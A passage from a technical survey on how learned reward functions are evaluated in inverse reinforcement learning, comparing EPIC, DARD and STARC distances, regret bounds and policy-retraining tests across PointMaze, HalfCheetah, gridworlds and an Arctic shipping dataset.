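Under A, all three averages are 0.5, so the adjustment is 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.5 at every step. Both rewards become 0.5 if the next state is Y and −0.5 otherwise, and their correlation rises from 0 to 1. Reward C has the same canonical form.

Removing shaping leaves other differences between rewards in place. The true and swapped rewards in the corridor depend only on where a step ends, so with uniform draws EPIC just subtracts each reward's mean, and their correlation stays at 0.5. On the 3 × 3 grid, Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of 0 between Sparse and Dense and 0.27 between Path and Cliff, which lead to different behavior once the agent can slip. For the equivalent sparse and dense rewards in PointMass, the estimated EPIC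 distance was below 0.001, but the raw episode returns had a correlation of only about 0.37.

EPIC does not fix the problem with episodes that end. Adding 2 to every reward in the maze leaves the canonical form unchanged, because the added terms cancel (2 + 2γ − 2 − 2γ = 0). The distance between the original and changed rewards is therefore 0 unless the comparison includes the absorbing state.

In large environments, EPIC estimates the averages from samples. With 4,096 samples for the averages and 4,096 for the correlation, 25 comparisons in PointMass took 17 seconds, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. A more precise version took just under two hours. Training policies instead would have taken about four hours with three random seeds. Gleave and colleagues also tried using gradient descent to find the shaping that brings one reward closest to the other. This took over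 eight hours and still put the equivalent pair of PointMass rewards at a distance of 0.58.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance D limits regret. If R is the true reward, then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers what the agents will do. It has to be large enough that, at every moment of an episode, neither of the two optimal policies is more than K times as likely to take a given step as the coverage distribution is to contain it. If an optimal policy takes a step that the coverage distribution lacks, no finite K works and there is no bound.

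The bound can be very loose. A grid with 9 states and 5 actions has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state, so uniform coverage gives each a probability of 1/405. If the agent always starts in the same cell and its moves are deterministic, its first step has a probability of 1, which makes K equal to 405. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 16 × 405 × 100 = 648,000 before including the norm.

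If the true reward is 1 for entering one goal cell and 0 otherwise, its norm is 1/3, so the bound on regret is 216,000 × D. No policy can have a return above 100, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.0005, which requires a correlation above 0.9999996. The theorem proves that regret approaches 0 as D does, but in this example it gives no useful bound at a distance of 0.03 or 0.1, which is typical of a good learned reward.

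Leaving out impossible steps would help, and Gleave and colleagues recommend it. Only 45 of the 405 combinations can occur in a deterministic grid, so K would fall to 45. But *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail if the coverage distribution differs from the one used to compute the canonical form. The canonical form draws the next state independently of the current one, so a matching coverage distribution must include impossible steps.

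### EPIC in PointMaze

In PointMaze, Gleave and colleagues computed the distance between the true reward and each reward they later used to train policies. They used three coverage distributions, taken from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, compared with itself | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | Good |
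| Regress | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | Good |
| Pref | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | Good |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | Poor |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | Poor |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | Poor |

EPIC does well on the four learned rewards. It ranks them in the same order in every column, each distance varies by less than a factor of 2 between columns, and the two good rewards are far closer to the true reward than the two poor ones are. Distance and regret also moved closely together during training.

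Mirage, which gives too much reward at one spot behind the wall, shows that the distance still depends on coverage after shaping is removed. On expert data the distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimation error when the true reward is compared with itself. On random data it is 0.017, lower than for either good reward, and the confidence interval is wide (0.003 to 0.035) because the result depends on a few visits to that spot. The distance clearly reveals the error only on the mixture, where it is 0.397. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.94 for raw episode returns on the same mixture.

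The opposite error also occurs. On data from the random policy confined to a small square, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.705 for Regress, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.01, and a distance of only 0.00003 for Mirage.

### DARD and the problem of impossible steps

In another test, Gleave and colleagues independently recombined states, actions and next states from random episodes. This raised the distance for Regress from 0.036 to 0.128. Many of the recombined steps are physically impossible, such as jumping across the maze in one move, and the network's training data included no steps like these.

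Every EPIC calculation includes recombined steps, because the averages in the canonical form pair each state with random next states. In the deterministic 3 × 3 grid, only 5 of the 45 combinations that go into the average for a state are possible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward's values for the impossible combinations may be arbitrary. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward still gives such a step a meaningful value, but a neural network was not trained on anything like it, and its errors there affect the canonical values of real steps.

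Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment's transitions to choose the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is a state it could reach from s′. Shaping cancels, as it does in EPIC. The last term still pairs S′ with an S″ that may not be reachable from it, but the two are usually close together. In the two-state environment, a random action is equally likely to lead to X or Y from either state, so DARD and EPIC give identical results.

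Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent heads for a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in a version of Reacher. They trained one network by regression on a shaped version of the true reward and another on preferences, then trained policies on both. The distances below use data from a random policy:

| Environment | Learned reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of the policy |
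|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. EPIC therefore put two usable rewards in Bouncing Balls about as far from the true reward as an uncorrelated one would be, and in Reacher it ranked the worse reward as closer. A control supports the explanation. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the regression network on recombined steps, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014, while the policy's return hardly changed.

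The Bouncing Balls result probably overstates how often this happens, because the researchers gave the networks input features chosen to be prone to such errors. The size of DARD's distances is also hard to interpret. In Reacher, DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but the distances were close (0.050 and 0.064) even though one policy scored 82 and the other 33.

DARD needs a transition model, which can be learned. Using learned models barely changed the distances in Bouncing Balls. In Reacher, on expert data, it lowered the distance for the regression reward from 0.184 to 0.143, because that reward was sensitive to small errors in the predicted states. An inaccurate model can therefore make two rewards look more alike than they are.

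DARD showed a more basic weakness in PointMaze. For a reward learned by regression, DARD's distance was 0.195 on random data and 0.480 on expert data, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. The PointMaze reward changes very little in one step, so after DARD subtracts the averages of neighbouring steps, mostly noise remains. Suppose rewards vary by 0.3 across a maze but by only 0.01 between neighbouring steps, and the learned reward has random errors of 0.01. The correlation is about 0.999 across the maze but about 0.7 between neighbours. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048.

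DARD also stays close to the data it starts from, so on expert data from PointMaze it would be as unlikely as EPIC to evaluate a step near the mirage.

### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues have a different objection to DARD. Its last term depends on both s and s′, so the transformation is not itself potential shaping, and it is unclear whether the transformed reward still ranks policies as the original does. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD. They propose STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of measures that use the environment's transitions and have proven regret bounds.

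A STARC measure first converts each reward to a canonical form that removes both potential shaping and redistribution among possible next states, the two additive changes that never affect how policies rank in a given environment. It then divides the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter. Finally, it measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. One canonical form that works is

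$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

where π is any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and V^π(s) is its expected return from s under R. The formula gives the amount by which taking action a once, and then following π, beats following π from the start. Estimating it requires only sample transitions from the environment. For rewards A and B, with a random π, it gives ½ for steps to Y and −½ for steps to X, the same as EPIC.

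EPIC and STARC can disagree when outcomes are random. Suppose a light turns red or green with equal probability whatever the agent does. Reward 1 is 10 for red and −10 for green, plus 1 if the agent presses the left of two buttons. Reward 2 is the same, except that it subtracts 1 for pressing left. The best policy is therefore to press left under Reward 1 and right under Reward 2. But the light accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so the EPIC correlation is 0.995 and the distance is 0.05. STARC averages over the light, so its correlation is −1.

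Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's regret bound to any pair of policies. Their main criticism is that the bound is proportional to ‖R‖₂, which can be huge when the gap between the best and worst policies is tiny. In the light example, the agent loses 1 per step, which is small next to rewards of ±10 but is all it could have gained. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, some pairs of rewards have an EPIC distance close to 0 and the greatest possible regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

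EPIC can also assign a large distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. For example, one reward might be 1 if the agent takes a certain action in state X and stays in X, and 0.1 if it takes the same action and ends up in Y. A second reward swaps the two numbers, and both are 0 everywhere else. Whatever the transition probabilities, both rewards rank policies by how often they take that action in X. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.5 and uniform coverage, the rewards' canonical forms have a correlation of −0.09, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.74.

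For STARC, Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let J₁ and J₂ be expected returns under the true and learned rewards, and d their STARC distance. Whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d$$

and there is always some such pair of policies for which

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\ge\; L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d$$

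U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the chosen measure, but not on the rewards. Together, the bounds mean that worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small. Any other measure with both bounds differs from STARC by at most constant factors, so there is little room to improve on STARC in theory.

Constant factors can still matter a lot in practice. Skalse and colleagues tested how strongly 223 measures correlated with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. When EPIC, DARD and STARC all normalised rewards and measured distance in the same way, their correlations were 0.778, 0.782 and 0.856. With other ways of doing so, STARC's correlation rose to 0.873, while that of one EPIC variant fell to 0.052. The environments had random outcomes, which favours a measure that averages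 over those outcomes.

Estimates in continuous environments are much rougher. In Reacher, they compared the true reward with four others on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated STARC distance |
|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The true reward multiplied by −1 | 1.71 |

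The order is right, but the first distance should be exactly 0 and the last exactly 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise, since the calculation adds up absolute values and errors can't cancel. Estimates this noisy can rank rewards, but putting 0.90 into the upper bound gives no useful information about an equivalent reward. Sampling also brings back the coverage problem, because an estimate covers only the sampled steps, while the theorems cover every step in a finite environment.

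### Whether a distance can bound regret from below

STARC's lower bound seems to contradict Gleave and colleagues, who say that no distance between rewards can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. Gleave is an author of both papers. Their argument imagines an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is zero however much the rewards differ. (This requires rewards that don't depend directly on the action, unlike those in the light example.)

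Both statements are true, because a STARC distance is specific to one environment. If the agent can't influence which states it reaches and rewards depend only on states, no action is better than any other, and the canonical form of every reward is zero. The STARC distance between a reward and its negative is then 0, which agrees with the zero regret. EPIC's distance between them is 1 in every environment. Because EPIC uses the same distance for all environments, that distance can't be small in this one without missing real differences in others.

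The two papers also define regret differently. Gleave and colleagues compare only the optimal policies, while STARC's bounds cover any two policies. In the corridor, the swapped reward has the right optimal policy, so its regret in the usual sense is zero. But it gives staying in cell 1 a return of 5 and going back and forth between cells 1 and 2 a return of only 2.37, while the true returns are 0 and 2.63. Choosing between these two policies by the swapped reward therefore loses 2.63, which is 28% of the 9.5 difference in true return between the best and worst policies. Accordingly, the STARC distance between the swapped and true rewards is 0.57, equivalent to a correlation of 0.84. A learned reward needs a small STARC distance to be safe for choosing between any two policies, including the mediocre ones that an imperfectly trained agent might end up with, but an agent can reproduce the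 expert's behaviour without one.

Closing cell 3 leaves only cells 1 and 2, which the two rewards rank in opposite order, so the STARC correlation falls from 0.84 to −1. EPIC's correlation stays at 0.5 because it is still computed over all three cells. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transitions of the environment in which the reward will be tested, which works if the researcher knows that environment in advance.

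## Retraining a policy: AIRL in PointMaze and preference rewards in HalfCheetah

Correlation, EPIC and STARC all compare the learned reward with the true one, so the researcher must still infer how an agent would behave. Retraining tests the behaviour directly, by training an agent on the learned reward and measuring how well it does the task. The result depends on which policy the researcher trains, for how long and in which environment.

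### The protocol

1. Freeze the learned reward, so that later training can't change it.
2. Initialise a new policy at random, with nothing carried over from the jointly trained one.
3. Train it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that sees only the learned reward.
4. Run the trained policy and record its average return under the true reward.
5. Repeat with other random seeds, and ideally with other rewards from fresh runs of the same method.

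A careful test also includes a control: policies trained on the true reward with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. Since nobody can usually compute the optimal policies that define regret, the control and the retrained policy stand in for them:

$$\text{estimated regret} = J_R(\text{policy trained on } R) - J_R(\text{policy trained on } \hat R)$$

Here J_R is the average true return over seeds. Unlike regret, the estimate can be negative, because the control may not be the best possible policy.

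Some papers report the *inverse learning error* instead. It compares the learner with the expert, state by state:

$$\text{ILE} = \sum_s \big|V^{E}(s) - V^{L}(s)\big|$$

V^E(s) and V^L(s) are the true returns that the expert's and the learner's policies get from state s. In the corridor with cell 3 closed, an expert gets 5 from either remaining cell and the robot trained on the swapped reward gets 0, so the inverse learning error is 10, while the regret from cell 1 is 5. If the expert is optimal, the two measures agree on whether there is a problem. If the expert isn't optimal, a learner can beat it and still have a positive inverse learning error, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference between the two returns.

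Neither formula specifies which of the learner's policies to use. An evaluator might score the jointly trained policy because it is available when reward learning ends and requires no further training.

### AIRL in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues scored both kinds of policy in PointMaze, where they also tested Mirage. They trained AIRL for a million steps on a large set of demonstrations (100,000 steps), once with a reward that depends only on the state and once with one that also depends on the action. They then trained nine new policies on each learned reward, running every policy for a million steps.

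| Reward | Jointly trained policy | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (control) | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Regress | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Pref | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |

AIRL appeared to have solved the task, judging by the policies trained jointly with its rewards. But after retraining, the estimated regret was 22.1 for the state-only reward and 25.5 for the other, about as high as for Mirage.

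Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the steps the jointly trained policy takes but not on the different steps a new policy takes. This fits how AIRL works. It derives the reward from a classifier that it keeps training to tell the policy's steps from the expert's. Early in training, the policy makes many mistakes, and the reward at that point steers it away from them. By the end, the policy moves much like the expert, so the classifier gets little further training on mistakes. A new policy also starts out making many mistakes, but it has only the final reward to learn from.

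The state-only reward's correlation with the true reward depended on which episodes were used. The published distances between episode returns convert to correlations of 0.40 on random episodes, 0.45 on expert episodes and 0.88 on a mixture of the two. A researcher who used the mixture, which best exposed the flaw in Mirage, could have accepted a reward that trains agents to miss the goal.

In the last column, where the wall has moved, policies trained on Pref scored 1.55 better than policies trained on the true reward. The true reward defines the task, so the policies trained on it must have fallen short of the best policy. An estimated regret of 1 or 2 in this maze is therefore weak evidence of a bad reward, though a regret of 22 is still strong evidence.

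The nine seeds also vary only the policy. Each AIRL row describes a single learned reward, the best of five by true return, so the seeds rule out bad luck in training the policy, but the reward itself could still be unusually bad. Fu and colleagues, who introduced AIRL, got better results in the same kind of maze, where agents retrained on their state-only reward consistently reached the goal after the wall moved. The PointMaze result therefore shows that a good jointly trained policy can come with a useless reward, but not that AIRL usually produces one.

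### When retraining beats the joint policy

The jointly trained policy can also make a reward look worse than it is. *f-IRL* (2020) introduced a method that adjusts a state-only reward until the agent visits each state about as often as the expert does. The paper retrained policies to convergence on rewards that f-IRL and a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning had learned from a single demonstration. The scores below are fractions of the expert's return, with f-IRL averaged over its three variants.

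| Task | MaxEnt IRL, joint | MaxEnt IRL, retrained | f-IRL, joint | f-IRL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the maximum entropy reward trained a new policy to 79% of the expert's return, although its joint policy had reached only 54%. Much of a joint policy's training uses earlier, worse versions of the reward, so this one may not have fully adapted to the final version. AIRL did badly in these experiments even at imitation. Its joint policy reached 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah, and a policy retrained on its reward got −3%.

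So retraining failures are not inevitable, and a method's joint score is a poor guide in both directions.

### More practice, worse rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied why learned rewards fail at retraining. They learned rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations. A policy acts, a labeller picks the better of two short clips, a network learns a reward from these choices, the policy trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats. They call this policy the sampler, and it plays the same role as the jointly trained policy in AIRL.

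Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program labelled 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, using the true reward with some realistic noise. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied only the total number of steps the sampler could train for, up to 8 million. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, for 50 retrainings. Unlike the PointMaze test, this design can separate a bad reward from a bad policy.

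As the training budget rose, the samplers' true returns increased but the retrained policies' true returns fell. Someone who chose a setting by the sampler's true return would therefore have picked the reward that was least useful for training a new agent.

Poor coverage is again the likely reason. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most of the clips for labelling showed good running. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the network trained on mostly good clips overfitted to them and learned little about the transition from falling about to running, which a new policy has to make first. The experiment doesn't isolate this hypothesis. But a reward too complicated to learn can't explain the failures, because HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a linear function of the network's inputs.

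The effect did not appear in a small gridworld, where the agent had to cross a 10 × 10 room to reach a rewarded corner. Training the sampler for longer did not make the retrained policies worse, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues think that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy or fails outright, with few outcomes in between.

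### Averaging several reward networks

A second gridworld shows more clearly how a retrained policy goes wrong. A wall with a two-cell gap divides its 20 × 20 cells into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. A good sampler therefore rarely goes outside, so the data contain almost no information about the reward there.

With a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of an ensemble of five networks trained on resampled data, every retrained policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases.

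The networks sometimes assigned a high reward to an outside cell without support from the data. If that reward exceeds anything available inside, the best policy for the learned reward is to leave. Averaging several networks makes these errors smaller. Suppose the errors in 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest will be about 2.7σ on average. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides this by √5, to about 1.2σ. Networks trained on overlapping data share some errors, so the reduction would be smaller.

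McKinney and colleagues did not test the ensembles on HalfCheetah, so we don't know whether they would fix the failure there. In the gridworld, unlike in every continuous task in this section, a failed retraining could only be due to the reward, because the researchers calculated the best policy for each learned reward instead of training one (strictly, the best policy with a small bonus for randomness).

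They also argue that if a reward can't train a new agent, the method that produced it has learned a policy with the help of a reward and shouldn't count as reward learning. Someone who needs only that policy in that environment can keep it and discard the reward. But someone who later wants to train a larger network or use a better algorithm needs the reward to work without the policy it was learned with.

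### Retraining on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, run the same check on rewards learned in a different way, with mostly good results. They add a learned correction to a flawed hand-written proxy in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. In each round they train a policy on the current reward and collect preferences between its episodes and those of a reference policy. The correction stays close to zero where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy gets a pair wrong, the correction tends to lower the worse episode's reward rather than raise the better one's.

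They then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with three new seeds. In all three tasks, the new policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The comparisons always included the reference policy's episodes, so the data always covered more than the latest policy's behavior. The hand-written proxy also gives sensible values in many places the comparisons don't cover. Either could explain why these rewards held up better than McKinney and colleagues' did on HalfCheetah, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

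Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies for more steps than they had used during the repair. The policies stayed as good or improved in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but in glucose control, performance eventually got worse. They advise retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair.

That is sensible practice, but it changes what a good score means. The glucose reward is safe for an optimiser of a certain strength, but a stronger one exploits a flaw in it. Regret assumes a perfect optimiser, so it could be large for the same reward that passed the test. The training curve under the true reward shows this dependence on the optimiser's strength, which a single score at the end of a fixed budget would have missed.

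### Changing the environment

All the results so far, apart from the moved wall in PointMaze, come from the environment where the method learned the reward. Fu and colleagues also trained new policies in altered environments, and many later papers have reused their tests.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses a failure that can occur when the transition probabilities change. Potential shaping still preserves the optimal policy after such a change, but only if the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Take the two-state environment with a discount factor of 1/2, where the true reward A pays 1 for each step that ends in Y, and shape A with Φ(Y) = 2. Moving from X to Y now earns 2, moving back earns −2, and staying in either state earns 0. Going to Y and staying there is still best. But suppose the method assigns these rewards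 to the agent's actions, so that choosing "move" in X earns 2. If the effects of "move" and "stay" are then swapped, choosing "move" leaves the agent in X and still earns 2. The agent will choose it forever, for a learned return of 4 and a true return of 0. It could have had a true return of 2 by going to Y and staying there.

Fu and colleagues found the same thing in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for acting in one state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and the policy trained on it was optimal after they replaced all the transition probabilities. AIRL with a state-action reward learned how much better each action was than the expert's average in the old environment, and after the change, a policy trained on that reward was only slightly better than random.

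Their other test altered the robot. They learned a reward from an ant running on four legs, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. An ant retrained on the state-only AIRL reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8, so copying the old behaviour did not help. The AIRL reward transferred well enough to produce forward movement, but its score was less than half the 315.5 achieved by an ant trained on the true reward.

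*f-IRL* repeated the ant test and reported 141.1 for its own reward. It appears to have copied its scores for AIRL (130.3) and the true reward (315.5) from Fu and colleagues, whose figures are identical. The −29.9 it gives for GAIL on the ant matches GAIL's maze score in the earlier paper, not its ant score. The 315.5 is not a proper control for 141.1 because the two papers used different training algorithms, and a control has to come from the same code and training budget as the policies being compared with it.

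The maze and the ant became standard tests. *OPIRL* (2021) used both and found that competing methods did not perform near-optimally when the maze changed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added an ant with legs twice as long.

*BC-IRL* (2023) changed the starting positions and goals instead. Its method adjusts the reward so that one more step of training on that reward makes the policy act more like the expert. In the simplest task, a point moves towards the centre of a plane in five steps, and the demonstrations form an X. The paper scored each method three times: with the policy learned jointly with the reward, with a new policy on the same starting positions, and with a new policy on starting positions that didn't overlap with the old ones. Scores are squared distances from the goal at the end of an episode, so lower is better.

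| Method | Joint policy | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact MaxEnt IRL | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning, an older method related to AIRL, produced the best policy when policy and reward were trained jointly, but its learned reward was the worst. The rewards from AIRL and f-IRL worked in ordinary retraining and failed only when the starting positions changed. With three seeds per method, some of the averages are imprecise (AIRL's 0.53 has a standard error of 0.78), but the gap for guided cost learning is far too large to be noise.

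The pattern was the same for a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. When the targets came from the same region as in the demonstrations, policies retrained on the BC-IRL and AIRL rewards succeeded 100% and 96% of the time. When the targets came from a much larger region, the rates fell to 76% and 34%. Retraining on the AIRL reward did no better there than reusing the original AIRL policy, which succeeded 38% of the time.

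### Why one changed environment is too few

If a second environment can reverse the verdict from the first, a third might reverse it again. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give an example with a robot that drives along smooth curves. Its user cares equally about short paths and gentle turns, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. One learned reward, A, has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and another, B, has 0.6 and 0.4. For each of two destinations, the robot takes the best path under each reward:

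| | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|
| First destination | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Second destination | 0.17 | 0 |

A is better on the first trip and B on the second. Both are equally close to the user's weights, so comparing weights could not have distinguished them.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, however close to optimal an imperfect reward is in the training environment, there is some test environment in which optimizing it yields almost none of the available return. This is a worst case over all environments, and the proof doesn't establish how often real environments are like that.

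They therefore measured it on three planning problems: the curve-driving robot, a simulated car and a robot arm that serves drinks. They drew 100 sets of weights at random as candidate rewards and picked users' true weights at random from the same 100. They then checked how well a candidate's relative reward (its return as a share of the best possible) in one environment predicted its relative reward in another. The average Pearson correlation was 0.44 for the curve-driving robot, 0.48 for the car and 0.80 for the robot arm. For individual users and environments it ranged from −0.57 to 1.00. Because the candidates were drawn at random rather than learned, many were further from the true weights than a decent learning method would get. Rewards that are all nearly right might transfer more reliably, or they might be harder to rank.

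Many robotics papers score a learned reward by its *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally over the samples, alignment is exactly the Pearson correlation between the two rewards. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss in return has no upper limit for any alignment below 1. In the same experiments, alignment correlated with the relative reward at only 0.41 to 0.45 on average. Retraining in one environment is not enough, but a score from another environment was at least as good a predictor as alignment in the two driving problems, and a much better one for the drinks robot.

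Their remedy is to use several test environments, perhaps chosen adversarially to find where a reward does worst. Randomly chosen environments would show typical performance, and an adversarial search could in principle bound the error.

### Objections to retraining

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Gleave and colleagues needed 16 minutes to train one policy on PointMass, one of the simplest continuous tasks. At that rate, testing a single learned reward with five seeds in each of three environments, plus a control for each run, takes 30 training runs, or about eight hours. EPIC needs only seconds. Every improvement to the protocol multiplies the computation, but the runs are independent, so a laboratory with enough machines can do them all at once.

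The second complaint is that retraining can make the reward look bad when the optimiser is at fault. More seeds help if the failures are due to chance. A control helps if the task is too hard for the algorithm, because the control then fails as well. Neither is enough when the learned reward has the right optimal policy but gives little guidance to a policy early in training. This partly explains AIRL's result with new starting positions in *BC-IRL*. The learned reward was high along the demonstrated X and uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave no guidance to a policy that started away from the X. The reward did peak near the goal, and training for 15 million steps instead of 5 million reduced the distance to the goal from 0.53 to 0.08.

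Two further checks can separate these cases. The first is to train for longer. AIRL's policies improved, which suggested that the optimiser was the problem, while the glucose policies got worse, which suggested that the reward was. The second is to score the retrained policy and the expert under the learned reward, much as Tien and colleagues did for their failed robots. If the retrained policy scores higher than the expert but does worse at the task, the reward is wrong. If it scores lower, the optimiser has failed to find a policy as good as the expert's, and the retrained policy's low true return is weak evidence about the reward.

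A weak optimiser can also make a learned reward look better than it is, because it may never find an error that a stronger one would exploit. A control run trained on the true reward won't reveal this, since the true reward has no such error. Here too, the best protection is to train for longer than seems necessary, or with a stronger algorithm.

The last objection is that a perfect score can hide an error in the learned reward. In Gleave and colleagues' example, the learned ranking is A, C, B instead of A, B, C. As long as A is reachable, every retrained policy goes there, whatever the seed, and so does the control. The estimated regret is therefore zero, and adding more runs won't change it. Retraining can expose the error only in an environment where A is unreachable. Moving the starting point, or making A harder to reach but still worth reaching, would leave the score perfect.

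If an agent can reach any of n outcomes and picks the best, each environment tests only whether the learned reward ranks the right outcome first. Checking the whole ranking requires removing the best outcome, retraining, removing the next best, and so on, which takes n − 1 environments. For 20 outcomes, that is 19 rounds of retraining, each with its own seeds and control.

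## When the measures disagree: Arctic shipping, mazes and a simulated kitchen

Researchers usually score a retrained policy under the true reward. When the experts are people, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers must use other tests. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, applied three such tests to rewards learned from Arctic shipping, and a different reward came out best on each.

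### Arctic shipping

The data come from position signals broadcast by 202 cargo and tanker vessels on 3,186 voyages in the Canadian Arctic, from July to October of each year from 2016 to 2024. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 6.9 km wide. At each step a vessel moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and the episode ends when it reaches its destination or after 512 steps. The learned rewards use 20 features, including wind, waves, sea ice, the distance and direction to the destination, and the vessel's characteristics.

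The researchers tested whether each vessel needs its own reward. MCE-IRL (maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning) learns one reward for all vessels, a weighted sum of the features. AIRL also learns one reward for all vessels, but represents it with a neural network. PEMIRL adds a summary of each vessel's habits, inferred from three of its other voyages. The researchers also ran the canonical form of AIRL, which separates a state-only reward from a shaping term, and the original PEMIRL code, which uses a different training objective from their own version.

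They tested the results on 41 vessels that were not in the training data:

- *Likelihood* is the probability that a model gives to the moves the real vessels made.
- *Route decoding* computes a complete route from the learned reward and compares it with the real one.
- *Retraining* freezes the reward, trains a new agent on it for 12,800 episodes and counts how often the agent reaches its destination.

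| Method | Log-likelihood per move | Goals reached after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −1.90 | 8.9% |
| MCE-IRL | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| PEMIRL | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| AIRL | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| AIRL, canonical form | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 61.7% |
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35.0% |

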